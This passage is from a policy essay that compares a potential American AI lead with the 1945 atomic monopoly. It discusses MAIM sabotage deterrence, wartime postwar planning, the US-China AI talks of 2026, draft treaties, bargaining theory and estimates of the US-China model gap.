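China could respond to an American lead by building its own advanced AI. Even the ruined Soviet Union built a bomb, and China starts from a much better position. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) puts the United States ahead in the most advanced models and computing, but credits China with many skilled AI engineers and cheap models. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) writes that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Even then, China would have AI that is advanced by any earlier standard, and it would not have to accept American terms to benefit from the technology.

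China can also refuse an offer and hurt the other side's economy by withholding exports. Britain had nothing comparable to withhold from the Americans in 1945. China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. In October 2025 it announced broad new controls on exporting them. Three weeks later, after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, China suspended those controls for a year, while the United States cut some tariffs and suspended a new export restriction of its own.

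Preventive action, meaning sabotage or attack to stop a rival before it becomes too strong, is the most dangerous possibility. In the late 1940s only the United States could seriously consider it, because the Soviet air force could not have bombed the American atomic plants in Tennessee and Washington state. With AI, the country that is behind could attack the leader's data centres, and would have a stronger motive to strike than the leader.

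In the illustration, a believable threat of sabotage lowers the leader's fallback. If it falls from 50 to 40 while the rival's stays at 35, the split moves to 52.5 for the leader and 47.5 for the rival. This assumes that the rival loses nothing by threatening sabotage, which is unlikely.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that the threat of sabotage would deter states from seeking sole control of superintelligence. Any country that tried would expect its rivals to disable its project first. The three called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

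Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the argument into three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the country threatening sabotage.

**China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence.** Delaney means by this that the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. The main reason to expect this is that AI might take over AI research and improve so quickly that a small lead becomes enormous. The leading country could then develop weapons its rivals could not match. China would also be in danger if the Americans lost control of their system.

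There are good reasons to doubt this premise. China might keep enough nuclear weapons to deter even a country with superintelligence. It can disconnect their control systems from outside networks, and an attack that missed a few dozen warheads would still be a disaster for the attacker. Many influential people in China also doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so they might not see the danger, real or not, until it was too late to act. Delaney gives the premise a probability of about 70 per cent.

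**If China expects this, it will attack.** It could start with cyberattacks on data centres, or pay criminals to cut their cables and power lines. More extreme steps include assassinating researchers, firing missiles at data centres, and detonating nuclear weapons high above the United States to wreck electronics across the country. Delaney counts the premise as true only if such attacks delay American AI by at least six months, which would erase most of a nine-month lead.

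China would have strong motives to act, since it could not be sure that a much stronger United States would leave its government alone. Promises to reassure China might help a little, but they would be hard to enforce afterwards. But China might hold back because it feared American retaliation, or because it expected to keep up by copying and stealing American models. Delaney puts the probability of this premise at about 60 per cent.

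**The United States will back down rather than risk a world war.** American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and China would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange. But American leaders might think China was bluffing, because it has issued many "final warnings" without following through. They might also move AI development into underground data centres or spread it over many sites. Delaney again puts the chance that the United States would back down at about 60 per cent.

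Multiplying the three figures gives about 25 per cent for the whole chain. The same figures imply about a 17 per cent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is the outcome most likely to lead to a major war. These are one researcher's guesses, and the premises affect each other. For example, if China expected the Americans to fight back, it would be less likely to attack.

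The argument also applies to other countries. Russia has a large nuclear arsenal and little prospect of leading in AI, so Delaney thinks it may have more reason than China to resort to sabotage.

### Is the threat credible?

Researchers at RAND think MAIM would fail. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr summarises an objection he and two colleagues made earlier. They argue that the threat is not believable because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also argue that the two countries' intelligence about each other's progress would be too poor to justify starting a war.

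*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that AI projects are easy to damage. The most advanced ones need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in huge data centres, which give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Security at most AI companies is poor, and blocking a few supply routes could hold up the best chips for months or years. A country could therefore slow a rival down without destroying everything.

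This answers part of the objection. Small-scale sabotage is believable because governments already attack each other's computer networks. Large missile strikes on a nuclear power's territory are much less believable, but a determined leader might not give up superintelligence unless it feared them.

The RAND researchers also pointed out that a country could lose as much by obeying the threat as by ignoring it. It loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja would limit the threat to the riskiest methods, above all handing AI research over to AI systems. A country could then avoid sabotage by using safer, slower methods, and would lose much less than if it stopped.

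It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, notes that nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, also treats a clearly communicated red line as a condition of deterrence, and concludes that MAIM in its current form does not meet the conditions for stability. AI capabilities improve in small steps, and a leader could keep each step too small to seem worth a war.

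Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research is a usable red line, and that vague threats can work too. They point out that rivals have not brought down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never said exactly what would make it retaliate. This comparison is not very convincing, because everyone would notice if the grid went down, while a country could automate its AI research gradually and in secret. They argue more convincingly that a rival could begin with minor sabotage as a warning, to show what it will not tolerate before a crisis.

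The most serious charge against MAIM is that it would make war more likely. Mazarr expects each side to watch the other with near-paranoia, ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. In the Cold War, by contrast, each side was relatively safe from a surprise attack because it could still retaliate after one. Hendrycks and Khoja say the danger comes from the race itself, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce it. Mazarr, however, expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, without a sudden leap to dominance, and thinks leaders who see this will feel less need to attack.

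Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI, and that the United States disperse, hide and harden its AI infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller also want the American AI industry to be harder to disrupt. If this worked, it would give the United States more leverage by improving its fallback if negotiations failed and weakening China's threat. But China could see these preparations as a sign that the United States was about to bid for dominance, and might attack before they were finished. Delaney, by contrast, suggests that anyone who wants MAIM to work should build data centres in remote places and stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, so that a rival could damage them without killing many people or starting a war.

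## Does an AI leader have anything like the wartime alliances and plans?

The United States and its allies worked out much of the postwar order before the war ended, while governments have agreed on far less about AI. When Japan surrendered in August 1945, fifty governments had already signed the Charter of the United Nations, and the plans for the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank were more than a year old.

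### Drafting the peace during the war

The planning began before the United States entered the war. In August 1941 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill met on warships off Newfoundland and issued the Atlantic Charter, a list of eight shared aims. In it they renounced territorial gains, promised peoples the right to choose their governments, and looked forward to a permanent system of general security. The Charter was not binding, and a phrase about "existing obligations" protected the British Empire's trade preferences. But it gave the Allies a common statement of aims, which 26 governments, including the Soviet Union and China, endorsed on 1 January 1942. They also promised not to make a separate peace.

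The next text came out of Lend-Lease. The State Department knew Britain could not pay for its supplies in money, so it asked for a promise about postwar trade instead. Keynes saw the first draft in July 1941 and was furious, because it seemed to require Britain to give up imperial preference. The two governments argued for seven months before signing an agreement in February 1942. Article VII committed them to work towards ending "all forms of discriminatory treatment in international commerce" and to start talks soon on how to do it. Roosevelt assured Churchill that Britain was not promising in advance to abolish its preferences. Article VII settled little about trade, but it brought the British into negotiations while they still depended on American supplies.

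Plans for a security organisation moved more slowly. American, British, Soviet and Chinese officials met at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington from August to October 1944 and agreed on most of the structure of the United Nations. They could not agree on whether a permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto in a dispute it was party to. Soviet officials also wanted a seat for each of the sixteen Soviet republics. At Yalta in February 1945, Stalin accepted an American compromise on the veto and settled for two extra seats.

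The San Francisco conference opened in April 1945, two weeks before Germany surrendered. When Soviet delegates tried to extend the veto to what the Security Council could discuss, Truman's envoy Harry Hopkins raised the matter with Stalin in Moscow, and Stalin gave way. Three months later, with the war over, Stalin told Molotov to concede nothing in London.

Wartime planners did not foresee everything. Nobody had drafted NATO or the Marshall Plan before 1945, and both were responses to problems that appeared later. Congress would not approve the planned International Trade Organization, so it never came into being.

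### How Britain and America agreed on money

The currency agreement took a lot of work, even between close allies. Keynes wrote his first plan in September 1941. Harry Dexter White, an economist at the US Treasury, started his in December, a week after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Both men wanted to prevent a return to the 1930s, when governments had devalued their currencies and restricted payments at each other's expense. But Britain expected to end the war in debt, and the United States expected to be the main creditor, so they disagreed about who should bear the cost.

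Keynes proposed a Clearing Union, a kind of bank for central banks. A country short of foreign money could overdraw its account up to a limit, and countries with large surpluses would pay a charge, as would those with large deficits. White proposed a fund to which every member would contribute a fixed amount. Members could buy the currencies they needed from it, and the United States could not lose more than it had put in.

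| | Keynes's plan | White's plan | Bretton Woods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total resources | About $26 billion in overdrafts | At least $5 billion in contributions | $8.8 billion in contributions |
| Most the United States might supply | About $23 billion | About $2 billion | $2.75 billion |
| Pressure on surplus countries | A yearly charge | Rationing of their currency if it ran short | Rationing of their currency if it ran short |
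| Freedom to devalue | 5 per cent, for countries in lasting deficit | Only with the approval of a large majority of votes | 10 per cent, and more with the Fund's consent |

The two treasuries exchanged drafts in the summer of 1942 and published them in April 1943. In talks in Washington that autumn, Keynes gave up the Clearing Union because Congress would never have accepted a liability of $23 billion. In return, Britain got a larger fund than White had first offered, more freedom to devalue, and a transitional period before it had to lift its currency controls. It also kept the scarce-currency clause, which would let other countries restrict their purchases from the United States if dollars ran short.

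Experts from the Allied countries published a joint statement in April 1944, and the Bretton Woods conference that July then took only three weeks. The agreement took effect in December 1945, more than four years after Keynes's first draft, and the Fund did not begin operating until 1947.

Some of the concessions Britain won had little effect. The negotiators had left it unclear whether a member could draw on the Fund as of right, as Keynes believed, or only after the Fund had examined its policies, as the Americans held. The American view prevailed after the war. The Fund never used the scarce-currency clause, even in 1947, when most of Europe was very short of dollars.

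Ikenberry gives the experts much of the credit for the agreement. Economists on both sides believed in managed economies and full employment, and they moved the talks from trade, where their governments were deadlocked, to money, where a compromise was possible.

Fighting Germany and Japan also gave the Allies a strong reason to put off their quarrels. British and American officers ran the war together through the Combined Chiefs of Staff, and civilians on joint boards divided up shipping, food and raw materials, so many of the people who planned the peace already knew each other. The United States also supplied its allies with about $50 billion of Lend-Lease goods, more than $30 billion of it to the British Empire and about $11 billion to the Soviet Union. Soviet officers did not sit with the Combined Chiefs, however, and few Soviet officials worked closely with foreigners. The partnership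 that produced the currency agreement was mainly Anglo-American.

### The 2026 talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have no such partnership, but their leaders met three times in 2026 and discussed AI. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, a Chinese spokesman said they had agreed to hold government talks on the subject, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had met once before to discuss AI, in Geneva in 2024, but announced no result.

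The talks sped up in September, when the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that each government alert the other to serious AI incidents. The two sides kept export controls on chips out of the discussion, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. When Xi visited Washington a few days later, the governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes a summit without major breakthroughs.

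The incident channel is still mostly a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said publicly who will staff it, which incidents they must report, or what either side should do after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. It also reports that Bessent wanted to discuss checks on advanced systems before their release, but China's public summary did not mention the subject.

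At the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced the agreement in a television interview, saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the new understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

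The Shenzhen understanding is a statement of principle by two leaders, like the Atlantic Charter, but their governments want different things. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. In 1941, by contrast, the United States was supplying Britain while the two countries drafted their common aims.

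The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), so the AI talks could suffer if the wider relationship gets worse.

### Summits and safety institutes

The broadest agreements on AI have come from international summits. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to say which risks they would consider intolerable. China signed the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. None of these texts binds a government to limit its own AI.

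Several governments have also set up institutes to test advanced models. In 2024, ten of these institutes or equivalent government offices formed an international network, which has run joint testing exercises. This gives officials from allied countries some practice working together, as the wartime boards did. But China is not a member, and the network cannot give orders to companies or governments.

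Scientists have gone further than their governments. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, endorsed a list of red lines for AI, including one against systems copying or improving themselves without human approval. Like the economists of the 1940s, they share a view of the problem across borders, but Keynes and White worked for their treasuries and could negotiate for them.

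### America's allies in 2026

American allies depend on the United States for the most advanced AI, much as Britain once depended on it for food and weapons. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a leading American AI company, to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable and Mythos models. It lifted the order at the end of the month but kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The order frightened Europeans, though Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks it was a hasty reaction to an alleged way around the models' safeguards and that they are wrong to see it as a rehearsal for blackmail.

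The United States has a project for organising its allies called Pax Silica, an American-led alliance meant to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips. The European Union joined in late June after receiving informal assurances that it would not have to copy American export controls. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, signed for it in Washington. He had mainly wanted a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, but Reiners reports that he did not get one.

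In November the United States tried to turn Pax Silica into a broader pact on economic security. European governments objected to the proposed pact's vague definitions and feared it would restrict their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). They also disliked that the United States insisted on the word "superintelligence", which the Trump administration uses for AI in general.

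Pax Silica is a weaker basis for a settlement than Lend-Lease was, because its European members joined without knowing what they would get. Under Lend-Lease, the United States supplied Britain first and bargained afterwards over what Britain would give in return, so British officials could see what cooperation was worth.

They also have other options, whereas Britain had no other supplier in 1942. Reiners notes that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are much cheaper than American ones, and that the EU and Canada are looking for ways to bargain together. China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Asia Times (2026).

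America's allies still have good reasons to stay close to it. They share intelligence and bases with the United States, have worked with it in NATO for decades, and increasingly distrust Chinese technology. An American AI leader would therefore start with older and more developed alliances than Roosevelt had in 1941, but it lacks an agreed plan for using them to govern AI.

### The White House Accord

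On 29 September 2026 Trump and six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) describes the four layers of oversight the companies accepted, including internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by their boards.

The commitments are voluntary and create no legally binding rules, though the White House is considering whether to give them legal force (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." No foreign government or company signed, and the auditors are not required to share their findings with other countries.

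The Accord might still help with a later international agreement. In the 1940s the American government owned the atomic bomb project and could make promises about it. Private companies build the most advanced AI, so the government would first need a way to find out what they are doing and make them keep any promise it gave to China. Outside auditors would be a start, but China could not rely on audits that it had no part in and that the companies were free to abandon.

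### A complete treaty with no government behind it

Researchers can write a detailed agreement long before governments want one. In November 2025 the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), with commentary and precedents for its articles. The team believes that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods could cause human extinction, and wants to halt work towards it, possibly for decades.

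Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council. The main limit is on the number of calculations used to train a model. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twenty times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models.

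To enforce this, governments would have to find the world's AI chips and track new ones as factories made them. Anyone whose chips had more combined computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could report how the chips were being used.

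Better algorithms could let developers build stronger AI within the limit, so the treaty would also restrict some research. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to check through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. If a country refused to stop, the coalition would begin with sanctions and visa bans and could go on to disrupt its project.

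Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist. They argue that governments may suddenly want an agreement, perhaps after a scare, and might then have too little time to write one. The currency plans give this argument some support, because the detailed work done before Bretton Woods allowed the conference to finish in three weeks. Scher and colleagues also warn that their plan would work less well as algorithms improve and chips spread, so a draft can go out of date before governments want it.

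Nobody has bargained over the AI treaty as British and American officials did over the White and Keynes plans. By 1944 those officials had spent two years finding out what the other side would give up, and the final agreement recorded those trades. Nobody has tested whether the United States would stop while it was ahead, or whether China would let inspectors into its data centres. The second question resembles the dispute over inspection that helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

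Aschenbrenner wants the leader to win first and then set the terms of a deal, while Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to stop before anyone wins. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### Could fear of AI replace a common enemy?

Some people hope that the danger of losing control of AI could unite rivals as the threat from Germany once did. An AI that escaped human control could harm every country, whoever built it. Both governments have accepted in general terms that humans should stay in control. Scher and colleagues add that a government that did not believe in the danger of extinction might still support a halt for other reasons, such as fear of mass unemployment or a surprise attack.

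The Cold War gives some reason to hope that rivals can cooperate without a common enemy. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962. Within ten months they had set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Fear of each other led them to accept measures that required little trust, and the AI agreements of 2026 are similarly modest.

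A more ambitious agreement would require each country to fear AI more than it fears the other. There is little sign of that yet. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* notes that the American action plan of July 2025 described "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Washington has since become more cautious, but when Bessent announced the Shenzhen understanding, he also said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Anyone who believes this will see slowing down as a danger in itself. In 1942, by contrast, nobody in London or Moscow thought that getting ahead of the other allies was the way to be safe from Germany.

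Governments also disagree about how likely a loss of control over AI is, whereas the wartime Allies could all see that Germany had invaded the Soviet Union. A serious accident could change governments' minds, but they might blame each other or conclude only that their rivals' AI was unsafe.

The wartime alliance broke down even though its members had shared a real common enemy. At Yalta the three leaders promised free elections in the countries they had liberated from Germany. Less than a month later, Soviet officials forced the king of Romania to appoint a communist-controlled government. The Western allies had no means of enforcing the signed agreement. The United Nations survived the break with Moscow partly because the Soviet veto kept it from making the Soviet Union do anything important. Bretton Woods survived among countries that still needed American money.

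The wartime plans therefore helped mostly where countries had other reasons to cooperate. They saved the United States years of work with Britain and Western Europe, and an AI leader could gain as much by preparing agreements with its allies now. With a rival, a plan would probably last only as long as the danger that produced it. The danger from AI might last longer than the war against Germany did, since it would not end on a particular day. But either country could come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that it had learned to control its own systems, and the country in the lead might well believe this first. It would then have less reason to keep the agreement, just when it was most dangerous to its rival.

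## Would other countries be able to see the lead?

Other countries could see most of what made America strong in 1945, but much of an AI lead would be hidden. This matters because a government decides what to concede partly by how strong it believes the other side is. If China's leaders doubted that the United States was far ahead in AI, the lead would win few concessions, however large it really was. If they overestimated the lead, they might concede more, but they might also attack before it was too late.

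### How hidden strength can prevent a deal

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agree on how a war would end should both prefer to settle on similar terms without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that they sometimes fail to do so partly because each government knows things the other does not about its own weapons, plans and willingness to fight, and has reasons to mislead the other about them.

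Suppose that a leader and a rival are dividing something worth 1 unit, and that the winner of a war would take all of it. The leader would win with probability p, and fighting would reduce the leader's payoff by c and the rival's by d. The leader can then expect p − c from war, and the rival 1 − p − d. If both sides use the same value of p, both would do better than war under any deal that gives the leader between p − c and p + d. If p is 0.7 and c and d are both 0.1, that range is 0.6 to 0.8.

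Now suppose the leader has secret AI systems. It puts p at 0.8, and the rival, who does not know about them, puts p at 0.5. The leader wants at least 0.7 and the rival will give up at most 0.6, so they cannot agree. This happens whenever the leader's estimate of p exceeds the rival's by more than the two costs combined.

The leader could announce that it is stronger than it looks, but a weak government would make the same announcement, so the rival would learn nothing from it. Fearon concludes that a signal is believable only if a weaker government might not want to send it. Mobilising troops can work for this reason, but it also makes war more likely.

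A rival that is unsure of the leader's strength also faces what Powell (2006) calls a risk-return trade-off. The more it offers, the more likely the leader is to accept, but the less it keeps. It might therefore refuse a demand even if it thought the lead was probably real.

Fearon's example of hidden strength is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were about even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had excellent intelligence about the Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. The Japanese government was willing to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but it couldn't safely convince Russia of its strength. The Russians would not have believed a boast, and a full explanation of how Japan planned to win would have helped them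 stop it. Russia made no real concessions, so Japan attacked and won.

A country leading in AI could face the same problem. It would want to exaggerate its lead to get concessions but also hide it to avoid theft or sabotage, so rivals could learn little from either its boasts or its silence. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds it. The essay attributes this risk more to another problem Fearon describes, the difficulty of making promises that will hold.

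Governments can disagree even when they have no secrets from each other. Fearon notes that analysts with the same information can reach different conclusions because the question is hard, though he does not count this as fully rational. Much of the disagreement about AI is of this kind. Aschenbrenner and the CNAS researchers can use the same American models but disagree about how much power AGI would bring. Showing Beijing every model in every American laboratory therefore might not settle how much it should concede.

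### What others could see in 1945

In 1945, Soviet leaders did not need spies to learn that the United States was rich. The Red Army had advanced on Berlin with American trucks, and American newspapers discussed the American loan to Britain in detail. Hundreds of Allied ships, most of them American, were in Tokyo Bay when Japan signed the surrender. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had proved that the atomic bomb worked.

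The number of bombs was secret, even from most of the people who might have had to use them. Truman himself had only a rough idea. In October 1946 he told his staff he thought there were about half a dozen, which he considered enough to win a war. He got his first formal briefing on the stockpile in April 1947, from the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The commissioners left the figure out of their written report and told him in person. He was shocked that there were so few and that none was ready to use.

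Secrecy let the Americans look stronger than they were. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Truman sent about sixty B-29s to Britain, and the press called them atomic bombers. None was equipped to carry an atomic bomb. Moscow may have learned this from Donald Maclean, a British diplomat in Washington who was spying for the Soviet Union.

Soviet spies had already told Stalin about the bomb project when Truman informed him in July 1945 that America had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. That September, Klaus Fuchs told his Soviet contact roughly how fast the Americans were making uranium-235 and plutonium. Physicists could use those rates to estimate the number of bombs, but their estimate would probably have been too high, because American production had problems after the war. Moscow may therefore have overestimated the threat even with good spies.

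### How the Americans detected the Soviet bomb

The Americans knew much less about the Soviet project. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it.

The United States had started work on a system to detect foreign tests only two years earlier. Weather planes carried paper filters that trapped dust from the air. On 3 September a B-29 flying from Japan to Alaska brought back a filter that was unusually radioactive, and other American and British planes collected more samples as the debris drifted around the northern hemisphere. Chemists found fission products on the filters. The products decay at different rates, so their proportions showed roughly when the explosion had happened. A panel of experts led by Vannevar Bush agreed that it had been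 a bomb, and Truman told the public on 23 September.

The Modern War Institute notes that even then, some senior officials did not believe, or did not want to believe, that the monopoly was over until they saw other intelligence that confirmed it.

The Soviet government had first exaggerated its nuclear progress and then hidden it, as one would expect from Fearon's argument. In November 1947, before the Soviet Union had a bomb, Molotov said that the secret of the bomb had long ceased to exist. In September 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested one, the news agency TASS suggested that the Americans had detected blasting at construction sites. Moscow had wanted to look strong before the test. Afterwards it had very few bombs and may have feared drawing attention to them while the Americans could still destroy them.

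### Why an AI lead is harder to detect

An AI lead would be harder for other countries to see than a nuclear one. A nuclear test releases debris that no government can keep inside its borders, while training an AI model produces a set of numbers that fits on a few disks. Satellite images of data centres cannot show what the models inside can do or whether researchers have found a better way to train them.

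According to the Modern War Institute's analysis, superintelligence could arrive without rivals being sure of it, and they probably could not tell when an AI had begun to improve itself. There may be no single moment to detect, since people may recognise superintelligence only slowly, especially if it does not resemble human intelligence. Governments have misjudged each other's technology before. Americans were surprised by the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 and, more recently, by the cheap, capable models of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

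Companies also have models that outsiders cannot use. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, reports that Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the company did not announce it until 7 April. It launched Fable 5, a public model of similar ability, in June. Outsiders therefore learned about Mythos Preview at least six weeks after employees got access, and waited more than three months for a comparable model. Such delays matter when the whole American lead may be only a few months.

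### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models varied widely in 2026. In July, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

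The smallest estimates of the lead compare test scores. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put the gap at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous twelve months, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The article refers to LiveBench, a public ranking of language models, but does not explain how the analysts calculated the percentages. By October the figure was about 3 per cent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), which also quotes a gap of 2.7 per cent for March from Stanford University's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence was still reporting a much larger gap in March, so the two cannot be measuring the same thing.

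Other researchers find the American model that a Chinese model matches and count the months between their releases. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It estimated each model's ability and each test question's difficulty together. In this method, a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on its ability minus the question's difficulty, so hard questions can separate models that do equally well on easy ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

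The tests DeepSeek chose implied a gap of only about two months. CAISI got the same score for DeepSeek's model as DeepSeek did on one public test, so the two estimates probably differ mainly because they used different tests. On a set of difficult school mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private software test that DeepSeek could not have prepared for, the scores were 44 and 78 per cent. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results.

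Later Chinese models came closer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable as an American model from December 2025. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which scaling01 placed less than two months behind on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and about five months behind on Epoch AI's index. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of short programming problems and tasks for AI agents, at which Kimi K3 is especially good, while Epoch AI's index accounts for how hard each test is.

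| Source | Chinese models compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | Best models, October 2026 | About 3 per cent |
| Stanford, in China Daily | Best model, March 2026 | 2.7 per cent |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
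| scaling01, Epoch AI index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |

In 2026, the American lead over China in released models is probably four to eight months. CAISI's results deserve the most weight because some of its tests are private. Epoch AI's index gives a similar result, and the British government's AI Security Institute had estimated a gap of four to seven months for open models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Ahmed's November figure of up to nine months is a warning about how far Chinese models may fall behind rather than a measurement. None of these estimates can include unreleased models, and scaling01 thinks the true gap is larger because American companies have been holding back their strongest ones.

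### Why percentages and months can move differently

A gap in months is roughly the gap in scores divided by how fast the leader's score has been rising. On an invented test, the leader scores 60 per cent and the rival 50. If the leader has been gaining 5 points a month, the rival is two months behind. A year later the leader scores 98 per cent and the rival 95, but with few questions left, the leader has been gaining only half a point a month. The rival is now six months behind, three times as far as before, even though the gap in scores has fallen from 10 points to 3.

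Rapid progress can have the opposite effect. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models were on average 8 points, or four months, behind the best closed models on its index. The best models had been gaining about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would have taken about seven months. The leaders were evidently improving faster in 2026, so each month of delay left a follower further behind in capability than before.

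How long ago the leader reached the rival's present level can also differ from how long the rival will take to reach the leader's. Based on the trend on Epoch AI's index, scaling01 expected Chinese models to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced it, although Kimi K3 was only about five months behind the best American models on the same index. The time needed to catch up matters more in a negotiation because it is how long the leader's advantage will last. But it has to be forecast, and each government will make its own forecast.

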